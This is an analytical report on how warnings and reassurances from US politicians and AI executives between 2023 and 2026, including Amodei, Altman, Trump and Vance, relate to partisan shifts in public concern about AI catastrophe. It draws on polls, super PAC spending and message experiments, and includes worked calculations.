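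Some executives also continued to warn about AI. In September 2025, Amodei said in Washington that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. Even during that year's push to accelerate AI, voters in each party could hear a warning from someone on their own side, although none of these people held as much power as the president.

### Executives and the president part ways in 2026

The executives moved back towards caution in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they proceed, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported the replies in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman, who had told senators sixteen months earlier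 that regulation must not slow the industry down, agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. He still did not call for licensing.

Within two days of the essay, Trump had rejected any limit on AI other than a strong, smart president, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). This was a much plainer cue than Vance's speech. Republicans no longer had to work out what their party's leader thought about slowing down, though they might also have noticed that Musk, one of the party's largest donors, disagreed with him.

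On 29 September Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord could reassure worried voters that someone was now in charge of the problem, or it could convince them that superintelligence must be dangerous if the president needed an agreement about it.

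### The midterm campaign

AI industry money had been shaping the November 2026 elections for more than a year. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates), began promoting light national regulation in August 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traced the network's $125 million to donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First, wanted stricter oversight and had raised $80 million, half of it from OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic.

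Both groups reported victories. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future supported and 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in the state in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. In South Carolina, the industry's committees backed a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Estimates of their spending on her range from $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* counts only one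 committee and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* counts two.

These sums are a poor measure of what voters heard about AI, because a committee funded by the industry can pay for advertisements that never mention AI. *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Leading the Future's plan to promote its candidates through television, mail and text messages so that they were "defined early". Most of the money also went into primaries, where fewer people vote. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending reached contested general-election races.

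Politicians may have been the more important audience. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into silence about AI safety. If she is right, its main effect on public opinion would be that politicians gave fewer warnings, and no one can count the warnings they withheld. The threat does not seem to have lasted. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, the same month Altman endorsed a slower pace.

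In the 2026 general election, many Democrats ran against the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centers to defeat Republican incumbents. After the vote, Greg Casar, chair of the House progressives, said the new Democratic majority had to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Voters in these states therefore heard a clear Democratic cue against the industry that autumn. The cue concerned electricity, work and wealth far more than extinction, so any rise in Democrats' concern about catastrophe would have to be an indirect effect of it or have another cause.

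### What researchers have counted

Choosing famous speeches is a risky way to establish a trend, because someone who expects a shift towards accelerating AI will remember Vance's speech in Paris and forget Hawley. The research on climate opinion counted press releases, votes and news stories. Researchers have begun to count statements about AI too, but most of these counts cover other subjects or other places.

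*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in legislation and congressional reports more than tripled from one Congress to the next, but the figures stop at the start of 2021 and count mentions of any kind. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Among speeches that took a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work. Of those from liberal, conservative and radical-right parties, 80% to 86% mentioned opportunity and around a third mentioned threat. Bannon and Hawley are unusual on this measure, because radical-right parties elsewhere have not emphasized fears about jobs.

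Studies of news coverage address catastrophe more directly. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles by type of risk and found that after the release of ChatGPT, articles about short-term risks multiplied, while those about long-term risks, such as the end of humanity, increased only modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. If American coverage was similar, the extinction warnings of 2023 were a small part of what people read about AI even that year. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets, both higher than the shares for outlets nearer the center. This comparison between outlets does not measure change over time.

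One series does cover these years, and it shows businesses disclosing more AI risks while politicians were supposedly talking them down. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) reports that the share of companies' annual reports mentioning a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Companies write these reports for investors, so few voters will have seen them. Companies also have legal reasons to list anything that might cost them money.

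None of these studies tracks what American politicians and executives said about catastrophe between 2023 and 2026. The shift towards acceleration therefore rests on selected examples. That would matter less if the only question were its direction, but a count could change the interpretation as well. With invented figures, suppose prominent people made these statements in each year:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
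|---|---|---|
| Warnings about catastrophe | 60 | 120 |
| Calls for speed | 40 | 280 |
| Warnings as a share of the total | 60% | 30% |

The number of warnings doubles while their share of all messages halves. A historian of speeches would say that elites had turned to acceleration, but more people probably hear at least one warning. In Zaller's model, the smaller share should lower concern, while the larger number should raise it among people who had never heard the danger described. The examples that follow show which way each sender leaned and when, but they cannot show the volume of messages from either side.

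| Sender | Date | Direction | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and signatories | March 2023 | Warning: pause development | AI companies, governments, news audiences |
| Altman | May 2023 | Warning: license powerful models | Senators, news audiences |
| Center for AI Safety and signatories | May 2023 | Warning of extinction | Policymakers, news audiences |
| Biden | October 2023 | Caution, with praise for benefits | Federal agencies, AI companies |
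| Governments at Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Warning of catastrophic harm | Other governments |
| Republican platform | July 2024 | Acceleration | Republican voters |
| Trump, revoking Biden's order | January 2025 | Acceleration | Federal agencies, AI companies |
| Vance | February 2025 | Acceleration | Foreign leaders, executives |
| Altman | May 2025 | Mostly acceleration | Senators |
| Senate, 99 to 1 | July 2025 | Against blocking state AI laws | States, AI companies |
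| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Acceleration, with some safety research | Federal agencies, AI companies |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 to November 2026 | Light regulation | Primary voters, lawmakers |
| Hawley | September 2025 | Warning | Conservative activists, senators |
| Bannon | October 2025 | Warning: ban superintelligence | Trump's supporters |
| Sanders | November 2025 onwards | Warning, with jobs and inequality | Progressives |
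| Public First | 2026 | Stricter oversight | Primary voters, lawmakers |
| Amodei, then Altman and Musk | September 2026 | Warning: slow the pace | AI companies, governments, news audiences |
| Trump | September 2026 | Acceleration | His supporters, news audiences |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Mixed | AI companies, news audiences |
| Democratic candidates | Autumn 2026 | Against the AI industry, seldom about extinction | General-election voters |

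## Who hears the signals about AI and whom they believe

Vance and Altman were speaking to officials and executives, so most voters could learn what they said only secondhand. Pollsters have often asked Americans what they think of AI, but none seems to have asked whether they had heard of the 2023 extinction warnings or Vance's speech. Estimates of how many people heard the signals therefore rely on indirect evidence.

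### How many people noticed the warnings

Surveys that mention the warnings tend to explain them before asking for opinions. On 3 April 2023, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, then asked whether they supported a pause. The 69% who did could have included many people who had not heard of the leaders' letter before the survey.

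YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) asked 1,000 adult citizens in late January, about two months after ChatGPT's release, how much they had heard about the chatbot. Of these, 54% had heard nothing and only 13% had heard a lot. Among people aged 65 and over, 68% had heard nothing. AI was much bigger news by May, but most people could learn of a one-sentence statement only from the news, whereas they could try a chatbot themselves or watch a relative use one.

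Search data suggest that some people noticed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google search interest in "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025 peaked when the statement appeared in late May 2023. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a far larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The researchers regard the smaller peak as a by-product of that story.

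The search data come from Google Trends, which reports searches relative to the busiest moment on the chart, so it can't show how many people searched. It is also better at detecting warnings than reassurance. Vance never mentioned extinction, so a listener he reassured would have had no reason to search for the word.

Two surveys by Rethink Priorities, a think tank, allow a rough comparison of worry before and after the statement. In April 2023, 72% of US adults worried at most a little in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, compared with 68% on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement. A randomly chosen adult from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, counting ties as half, whereas identical answers in both months would give 50%. The researchers could not rule out that worry had stayed the same.

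Altman's Senate hearing also took place between the two surveys, so the statement may not have caused even this small rise. The comparison would miss an effect that took weeks to spread, or a fear of extinction that people did not count as a daily worry. Still, the most widely publicised extinction warning of 2023 does not seem to have made Americans much more anxious about AI straight away.

### How a speech reaches people who missed it

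If few people notice a speech on the day, it can influence the rest only when others repeat it. Suppose 20 news items mention a speech and each reaches a random 3% of adults. The share who come across at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46

or 46%. If only five of the items explain what the speaker thinks about the danger of AI, that share drops to 14%. Real audiences overlap, because people who read one political story tend to read others, so the true shares would be lower. Vance's speech was probably closer to the case with five items, since news reports treated it mainly as a story about regulation. If half of the people who got his message accepted it, about 7% of adults would be reassured at most, and only those who were worried beforehand would lower the polls.

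When a warning is repeated, people can also hear it from someone new. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a conservative opinion column from March 2026, explains public distrust of the AI industry by citing Musk's remark about a 20% chance of annihilation, Amodei's 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction. Amodei had given his figure about six months earlier. A conservative who would never seek out Amodei's opinion could hear it from a writer on her own side, along with a reason to take it seriously. One column can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a warning from 2025 could still reach new people the following year.

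Most voters do not look up political leaders' views on AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later. A quarter had looked for a political leader's position on AI or automation, while about 40% had read at least one article or blog post on either subject. The first survey may have made them curious, so the shares are probably lower among people who never took it. There was also little to find, as the paper reports that AI and automation were not prominent in the platforms or social media posts of American and European parties.

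### Trust in executives and politicians

Most people who do hear from AI executives distrust them. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in executives at AI companies, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The same poll found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) were both worried and distrustful. Distrust of the companies evidently does not stop people from believing in the danger, and may be one reason they do. Quinnipiac University Poll also reports that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards.

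This distrust is older than the industry's turn towards acceleration. In August 2023, most voters did not trust technology executives to regulate their own use of AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned the poll, and the poll's question differs too much from Quinnipiac's to show a trend. But the result suggests that Altman and his colleagues faced a sceptical audience even when they were warning about AI themselves.

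The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes a 2026 Pew report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies could develop it responsibly. Trust in government partly depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI.

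The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in an autumn 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. Some of them must have been Republicans. If Republicans and people who lean towards the party make up 45% of adults, everyone else makes up only 55%, so at least 12% of adults were Republicans or leaners who disapproved, which is more than a quarter of that group.

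That does not mean two-thirds of the country would ignore whatever Trump says about AI. Fear of the technology may have led people who already felt it to disapprove because he refused to slow it down. A Republican can also dislike his policy on data centers and still believe him when he dismisses talk of catastrophe.

Party labels may sway people less on AI than on other issues. In the same survey, only about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each group trusted neither party. The experiments on party cues described earlier mostly concerned subjects such as taxes and guns, where voters know what their party stands for, so their results may overstate how readily people would follow their party on AI.

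### Whether a distrusted executive can reassure

A voter can learn something from an executive she distrusts, depending on why she thinks he is speaking. The table uses invented numbers for a voter who starts out believing there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger. It shows how she should revise that figure after a statement from an executive who knows whether it does, given three views of his motives.

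| Her view of the executive | Chance he warns if danger is serious | Chance he warns if danger is slight | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He usually tells the truth | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| He avoids warnings because they hurt sales | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| He warns to make his product sound powerful | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The estimates follow from Bayes' rule, which compares how likely he would be to make the statement in each case. If she thinks he avoids warnings, for instance, her estimate after hearing one is

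(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.33

An AI executive's reassurance barely changes a voter's mind, because she expected him to give it whether or not it was true. A warning changes her mind much more, because it seems to go against his interest. That advantage disappears if she decides that warnings also help him, either by advertising the power of his product or by bringing in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vance made a version of this second argument in Paris, and voters who accepted it would have had less reason to believe executives' warnings.

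If most voters see executives as reluctant to admit risks, Altman's optimism in 2025 could not have directly calmed many of them. He may have had more effect by no longer warning about AI, since people forget alarming remarks that nobody repeats. These conclusions come from a model, and real voters may simply ignore anyone they dislike. Robison's experiments on lobbying also suggest that cues are less persuasive when people suspect the motives behind them, but those cues came from political parties.

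### Experiments that vary the message or the messenger

In April 2023, YouGov ran a small test of the technology leaders' influence by splitting respondents to its second survey into three groups. The first read only a question about a six-month pause, the second also read about the open letter, and the third read about both the letter and the opposition to it. Support for a pause was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively, a range that Rethink Priorities used as a baseline for its own survey. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error for the 3-point difference between the first two is at least 7 points, so the letter could have had a moderate effect or none. Some people in the first group had probably already seen the letter in the news.

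Battiston and his co-authors ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 respondents in the three countries. In October and early November 2024, they asked some respondents to read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced version combined the two. A control group read nothing. The table shows, in percentage points, how each statement changed answers compared with the control group.

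| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement affected demand for intervention more than the optimistic one did, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. Warnings about job losses mostly affected optimists, and reassurance mostly affected pessimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, perhaps because the politician was invented and respondents had no prior opinion of them. The result may not hold for a well-known politician such as Trump.

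Even these effects did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again, those who had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted politicians to do. With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up was probably large enough to detect the pessimistic statement's original effect of 6.7 points, but not the optimistic statement's 2.6. The researchers note that Trump's election and the fall of Germany's government came between the surveys and may have outweighed what people had read. Other news can weaken the effect of real political speeches in the same way. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it far more closely than most voters read a news report.

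*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tests the effects of both a message's content and its source. In 2025, some of the study's 2,142 American participants read a text about AI's environmental benefits or costs, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. A control group that read no text gave an average rating of 8.5.

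| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Environmental costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes relative to the control group. The content of the text had a large effect, and changing the messenger made little difference. However, this was a limited test of messengers. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority behind them, and neither messenger belonged to a party or stood to profit from AI. The result fits the view that a warning from scientists loses little of its effect when a newspaper repeats it, but it can't show that voters would respond to a scientist and the head of an AI company in the same way.

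Reading about environmental costs also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while reading about environmental benefits did not clearly change that rating. In the 2026 campaign, Democratic candidates attacked data centers and rarely mentioned extinction, but criticism of electricity use might still have made voters more fearful of AI in general. However, expecting AI to be bad for humanity is very different from expecting it to end humanity, and Brodeur and colleagues measured the change immediately after participants read the text.

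Mitts and Raviv also varied the content and source of media messages in a representative survey of Americans, but their results do not appear to be public. The messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of chatbots, and the main outcome was support for regulation, so the results would be only indirect evidence about fear of catastrophe.

### How people respond to extinction warnings

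When shown the Center for AI Safety's statement in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, 59% of US adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who gives that answer may not be very afraid, but can still reasonably think the risk deserves attention.

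The think tank then asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed with the statement this time, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted their reasons by theme. The most common, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems, such as climate change, were more important. Of the same group, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction (only about 7% of the whole sample), and 22% thought that AI was not dangerous yet. Some people gave more than one reason. Distrust of the statement's signatories was not among the themes. This suggests that people can judge such a warning largely by its content, although respondents may not have known who had signed it.

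Those objections also suggest which kinds of reassurance might work. A politician who says that jobs or China should come first repeats a view many sceptics already hold, and does not need to persuade anyone that AI is safe. The belief that AI is not yet dangerous seems less stable, because people can abandon it as the technology improves, whatever leaders say.

Messages about extinction are poor at moving people to act, according to a test that Trippenbach and his co-authors ran with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and gave every respondent 15 sets of four. From each set, respondents picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction messages had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic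 groups.

The method compares messages only with one another. If a message about jobs made 12% of people willing to act and one about extinction made 8% willing, extinction would score lower even though it had persuaded many people. The test also measured how willing people were to act, not how worried they were. Someone who finds extinction frightening might still sign the petition about children because she thinks it is more likely to achieve something. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people push away reminders of death, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI.

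The organisations behind these studies have an interest in the subject. Two of the researchers who ran the message test work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences it can mobilise over AI risks, and their results support the strategy they recommend of campaigning on jobs and children. Rethink Priorities describes itself as independent and non-partisan in Elsey and Moss (2023), *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, but its report on disagreement with the statement includes advice on communicating AI risk. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda. Some of the findings are unwelcome to people who want the public to fear extinction, so deliberate bias is a less likely explanation for those findings. The choice and wording of the messages could still have affected the rankings, and the researchers say they tested only a small number of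 possible messages.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to a position on AI catastrophe attributed to Trump, Vance, Altman or Amodei. Such an experiment would be the most direct way to find out whether hearing these leaders makes people more or less afraid.

A workable version would have seven groups. Six would read either a warning or a reassurance, attributed to Trump, to Altman or to nobody, and the seventh would read nothing. Everyone would then answer YouGov's question about the end of the human race. Republicans and Democrats might move in opposite directions, so the researchers would need all seven groups in each party, or 14 in total. With as many respondents as Battiston's experiment, each group would have about 815 people. If 45% of the control group were concerned, the smallest effect that the researchers would have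 an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 815) = 0.07

or 7 points. An experiment of this size could therefore just detect effects like those that Guisinger and Saunders found on the issue whose starting point was closest to that of AI. Differences between senders would probably be smaller and require more people.

Quoting Altman would not require deception, because he has both warned and reassured the public about AI. Quoting Trump is harder, because his 2024 remark about the danger of AI concerned fake videos, and leaving out that context would mislead participants. The researchers could instead use a fictional quotation and tell participants afterwards that it was made up.

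They should also ask participants beforehand what they think each man's position is, since people who already know it have received the cue. A second interview two months later would test whether the effect lasts. Finally, they should let some participants choose which news stories to read, because the other groups have no choice about hearing the message. If 30% of Republicans opened a story about Trump's reassurance and it lowered their concern by 7 points, concern among all Republicans would fall by about 2 points.

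## How Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on whose cues people followed is how opinion changed within each party. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life until 2024, but less worried by June 2026. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, who felt more concerned than excited.

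| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans | Average of the two parties | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45 | 31 | −14 | 38 | 37 |
| December 2022 | 45 | 31 | −14 | 38 | 38 |
| July–August 2023 | 59 | 46 | −13 | 52.5 | 52 |
| August 2024 | 55 | 46 | −9 | 50.5 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | +1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 49 | 56 | +7 | 52.5 | 52 |

The 2021 figures are less comparable because Pew Research Center worded the question differently that year. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Zaller's model predicts this parallel movement when leaders of both parties give the same warning. But ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the December survey, and people in both parties could have reacted to it without cues from their leaders.

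After 2023, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Nearly all the Republican movement was into the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which rose from 31% to 40%. The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned rose only from 9% to 10%. If Republican leaders' talk of opportunity had an effect, it made their voters more ambivalent.

### How the changes cancelled out

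Leaving aside people who lean towards neither party, the change in the national figure is each party's change multiplied by its share of the population. If the parties are equally large, the change from 2023 to 2026 is

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

The national figure would barely change even if the parties were not exactly equal in size. With 45% Republicans, 47% Democrats and no change among the other 8%, it would rise by 0.2 points, which would disappear in rounding. If Democrats had stayed at their 2023 level, the same Republican decline would have lowered the national figure by about 5 points, and someone who saw only the total might have concluded that the White House had reduced concern nationwide.

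Partisan shifts that cancel out would leave the national average unchanged, so they cannot explain the 10-point fall in concern about extinction in YouGov's series between April 2023 and late 2024. For the average to fall that far, concern must have fallen by at least 10 points in at least one group. In Pew's surveys, Republican concern about everyday AI fell by only 4 points between the summers of 2023 and 2024, and Democratic concern did not change. So either extinction and everyday AI are separate worries, or much of the drop in YouGov's series came after August 2024.

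### Liberals and conservatives moved most

Pew attributes the changes largely to liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly among other Democrats or other Republicans. If it had not changed at all in those groups, liberals would have to be 56% of Democrats (10/18) and conservatives 71% of Republicans (10/14) to produce the 10-point change in each party. Those shares are plausible, so liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans could account for nearly all of the change.

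This looks like Zaller's polarization effect, in which attentive partisans separate when their leaders disagree. However, Zaller's prediction is about how closely people follow politics, whereas Pew grouped people by ideology. Strong liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics more than moderates do, but there are many exceptions.

An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose only attention counts, so that concern rises by 25 points among attentive Democrats and not at all among the rest. If 72% of liberals and 20% of other Democrats are attentive, concern rises by 18 points among liberals and 5 among the others, and Pew might be unable to distinguish the 5-point rise from chance. Now suppose only ideology counts, and concern rises by 18 points among liberals whether or not they follow politics. To tell the two cases apart, Pew would have to report attentive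 and inattentive liberals separately. In the first case, concern would rise by 25 points among attentive liberals and not at all among inattentive ones. In the second, it would rise by 18 points in both groups.

Ideology could matter apart from party, because a committed liberal has more reason than a moderate Democrat to believe Bernie Sanders when he says that billionaires are building dangerous machines.

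### Concern about the end of humanity

YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Reassurance from Republican leaders should have lowered concern among conservatives, who are most likely to trust them. It cannot explain the 19-point rise among liberals, but warnings from Democrats or a backlash against Trump's promotion of AI could.

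If each survey included 300 conservatives and YouGov's weights were as uneven as in March 2025, the margin of error for the change in conservative concern is about 11 points, so concern could have fallen by about 10 points or risen by nearly as much. The rise in liberal concern is well above that margin.

Republican reassurance could also have worked by preventing a rise in concern. If the incidents and warnings of 2026 would have raised concern by 15 points in every group without any comment from politicians, then conservatives ended up 16 points below where they would have been, and liberals only 4 points above. Republican reassurance would then have had the larger effect, even though conservative opinion hardly changed.

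Independents, who have no party leader to follow, provide one test of this possibility. In an Economist/YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Independents were twice as far from Republicans as from Democrats, as they would be if something had held Republican concern down. But the moderates in Pew's surveys had not become significantly more concerned by June 2026, which is evidence against a general rise before then. Independents may also have been closer to Democrats on this question all along.

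Conservative Republicans became much less concerned about everyday AI, while conservatives' fear of extinction stayed about the same. The administration's message may explain the difference, since Vance left extinction out of his speech in Paris. A listener could have come away with a better opinion of AI at work without changing their mind about the risk of extinction. Conservatives also heard warnings from Bannon and Hawley, which may have offset any reassurance from the White House.

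### Democratic cues, backlash or a change of president

The rise in concern among liberals is hard to attribute to one cause. Democratic politicians criticised the AI industry increasingly often in 2025 and 2026, but seldom over extinction, so they could have raised fear of extinction only indirectly. Backlash against a president whom liberals dislike and who visibly favours AI could also have raised concern, even without any message from Democrats.

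Changes in the reputation of AI companies fit the backlash account. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 (Washington Times, 2026). By 2026 Republicans' views had improved, while Democrats' favourable views had almost disappeared. The companies' executives spent much of that time working with the Trump administration, and Democrats may have come to see them as its allies. Democrats may equally have disliked what the companies did, or listened to Democratic politicians who attacked the companies.

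Liberals might also have become more worried without reacting to anyone's message. In a survey from February and March 2026, YouGov found that 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly. For the military, the figures were 77% and 47%. If Democrats expect the government to handle a dangerous technology badly after their party loses the presidency, they have a reason to fear it more. A panel survey could test this by asking the same people, before and after a change of president, how worried they are about AI and how much they trust the government to control it.

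### The size of the party gap in 2026

The gap between the parties depends heavily on what the pollster asks. The table below includes the September survey that Politico commissioned, which The Blaze breaks down by 2024 presidential vote, and an Associated Press poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
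|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Politico | Almost certain or a significant risk | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| YouGov, February–March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Politico | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Economist/YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Associated Press | Extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | About two-thirds | About 4 in 10 | About 27 |

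The parties differ most on AI's risks in general and on the environment, where Democrats had long been more worried. They differ by no more than 9 points on human survival. Democrats who call AI's risks very serious may be thinking of electricity bills or discrimination, so the 24-point gap on that question is weak evidence of a divide over catastrophe.

Several things could explain why similar shares of Republicans and Democrats chose "almost certain." People who are sure that AI will destroy humanity may hold religious or long-standing beliefs that politicians do not affect. Some people also pick extreme answers in online surveys without reading them, and they are probably about as common in one party as the other.

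Two other studies found little connection between politics and worry. CBS News reported in September 2026 that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which also included other demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

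Those results are compatible with a large partisan shift. For two equally large parties, the share of the variation in answers that party accounts for is

(difference between the parties)² / 4p(1 − p)

where p is the overall share who are concerned. On Pew's figures it was 1.7% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2026. Knowing someone's party therefore helped less in guessing their answer in 2026 than three years earlier, although the difference between the parties had shifted by 20 points. The parties had swapped places, and a survey taken near the crossing point finds almost no difference between them. Clearer Thinking's study came a few months after Pew found the parties level.

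### Expressive answers

Some of the movement may be expressive responding. A Democrat who is no more frightened of AI than before might say she is very concerned as a way to express opposition to Trump. John Bullock and his colleagues found in 2015 that paying people for correct answers to factual questions, such as how the economy had changed under a president, shrank the gap between the parties by more than half. Researchers cannot use this method on concern, because questions about concern have no correct answer.

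The answers to Politico's question give some evidence that Democrats were reporting a moderate worry rather than condemning the president's policy. They were more likely than Republicans to choose "significant risk", but no more likely to choose "almost certain", which would have been the easiest way to condemn the policy. Pew's question mentions neither a party nor a politician, so it gives people less of a prompt to take sides than a question about Trump's handling of AI.

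Republicans' answers about jobs are also hard to explain as loyalty to the administration. In Paris, Vance promised that AI would never replace human beings. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 70% in 2024 to 68% in 2026, while the share expecting more jobs went from 4% to 7%. Republicans could have shown support for the administration by predicting more jobs, but few did. Vance's promise also seems to have reassured few of them.

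### Voters who changed party

The figures could also have moved without anyone changing their mind about AI, if worried Republicans became Democrats and unworried Democrats became Republicans. In 2023, 59 of every 100 Republicans were more concerned than excited. If ten of those 59 had switched parties with ten Democrats who were not, the number of concerned Republicans would have fallen to 49 and the number of concerned Democrats would have risen from 46 to 56, matching Pew's result exactly.

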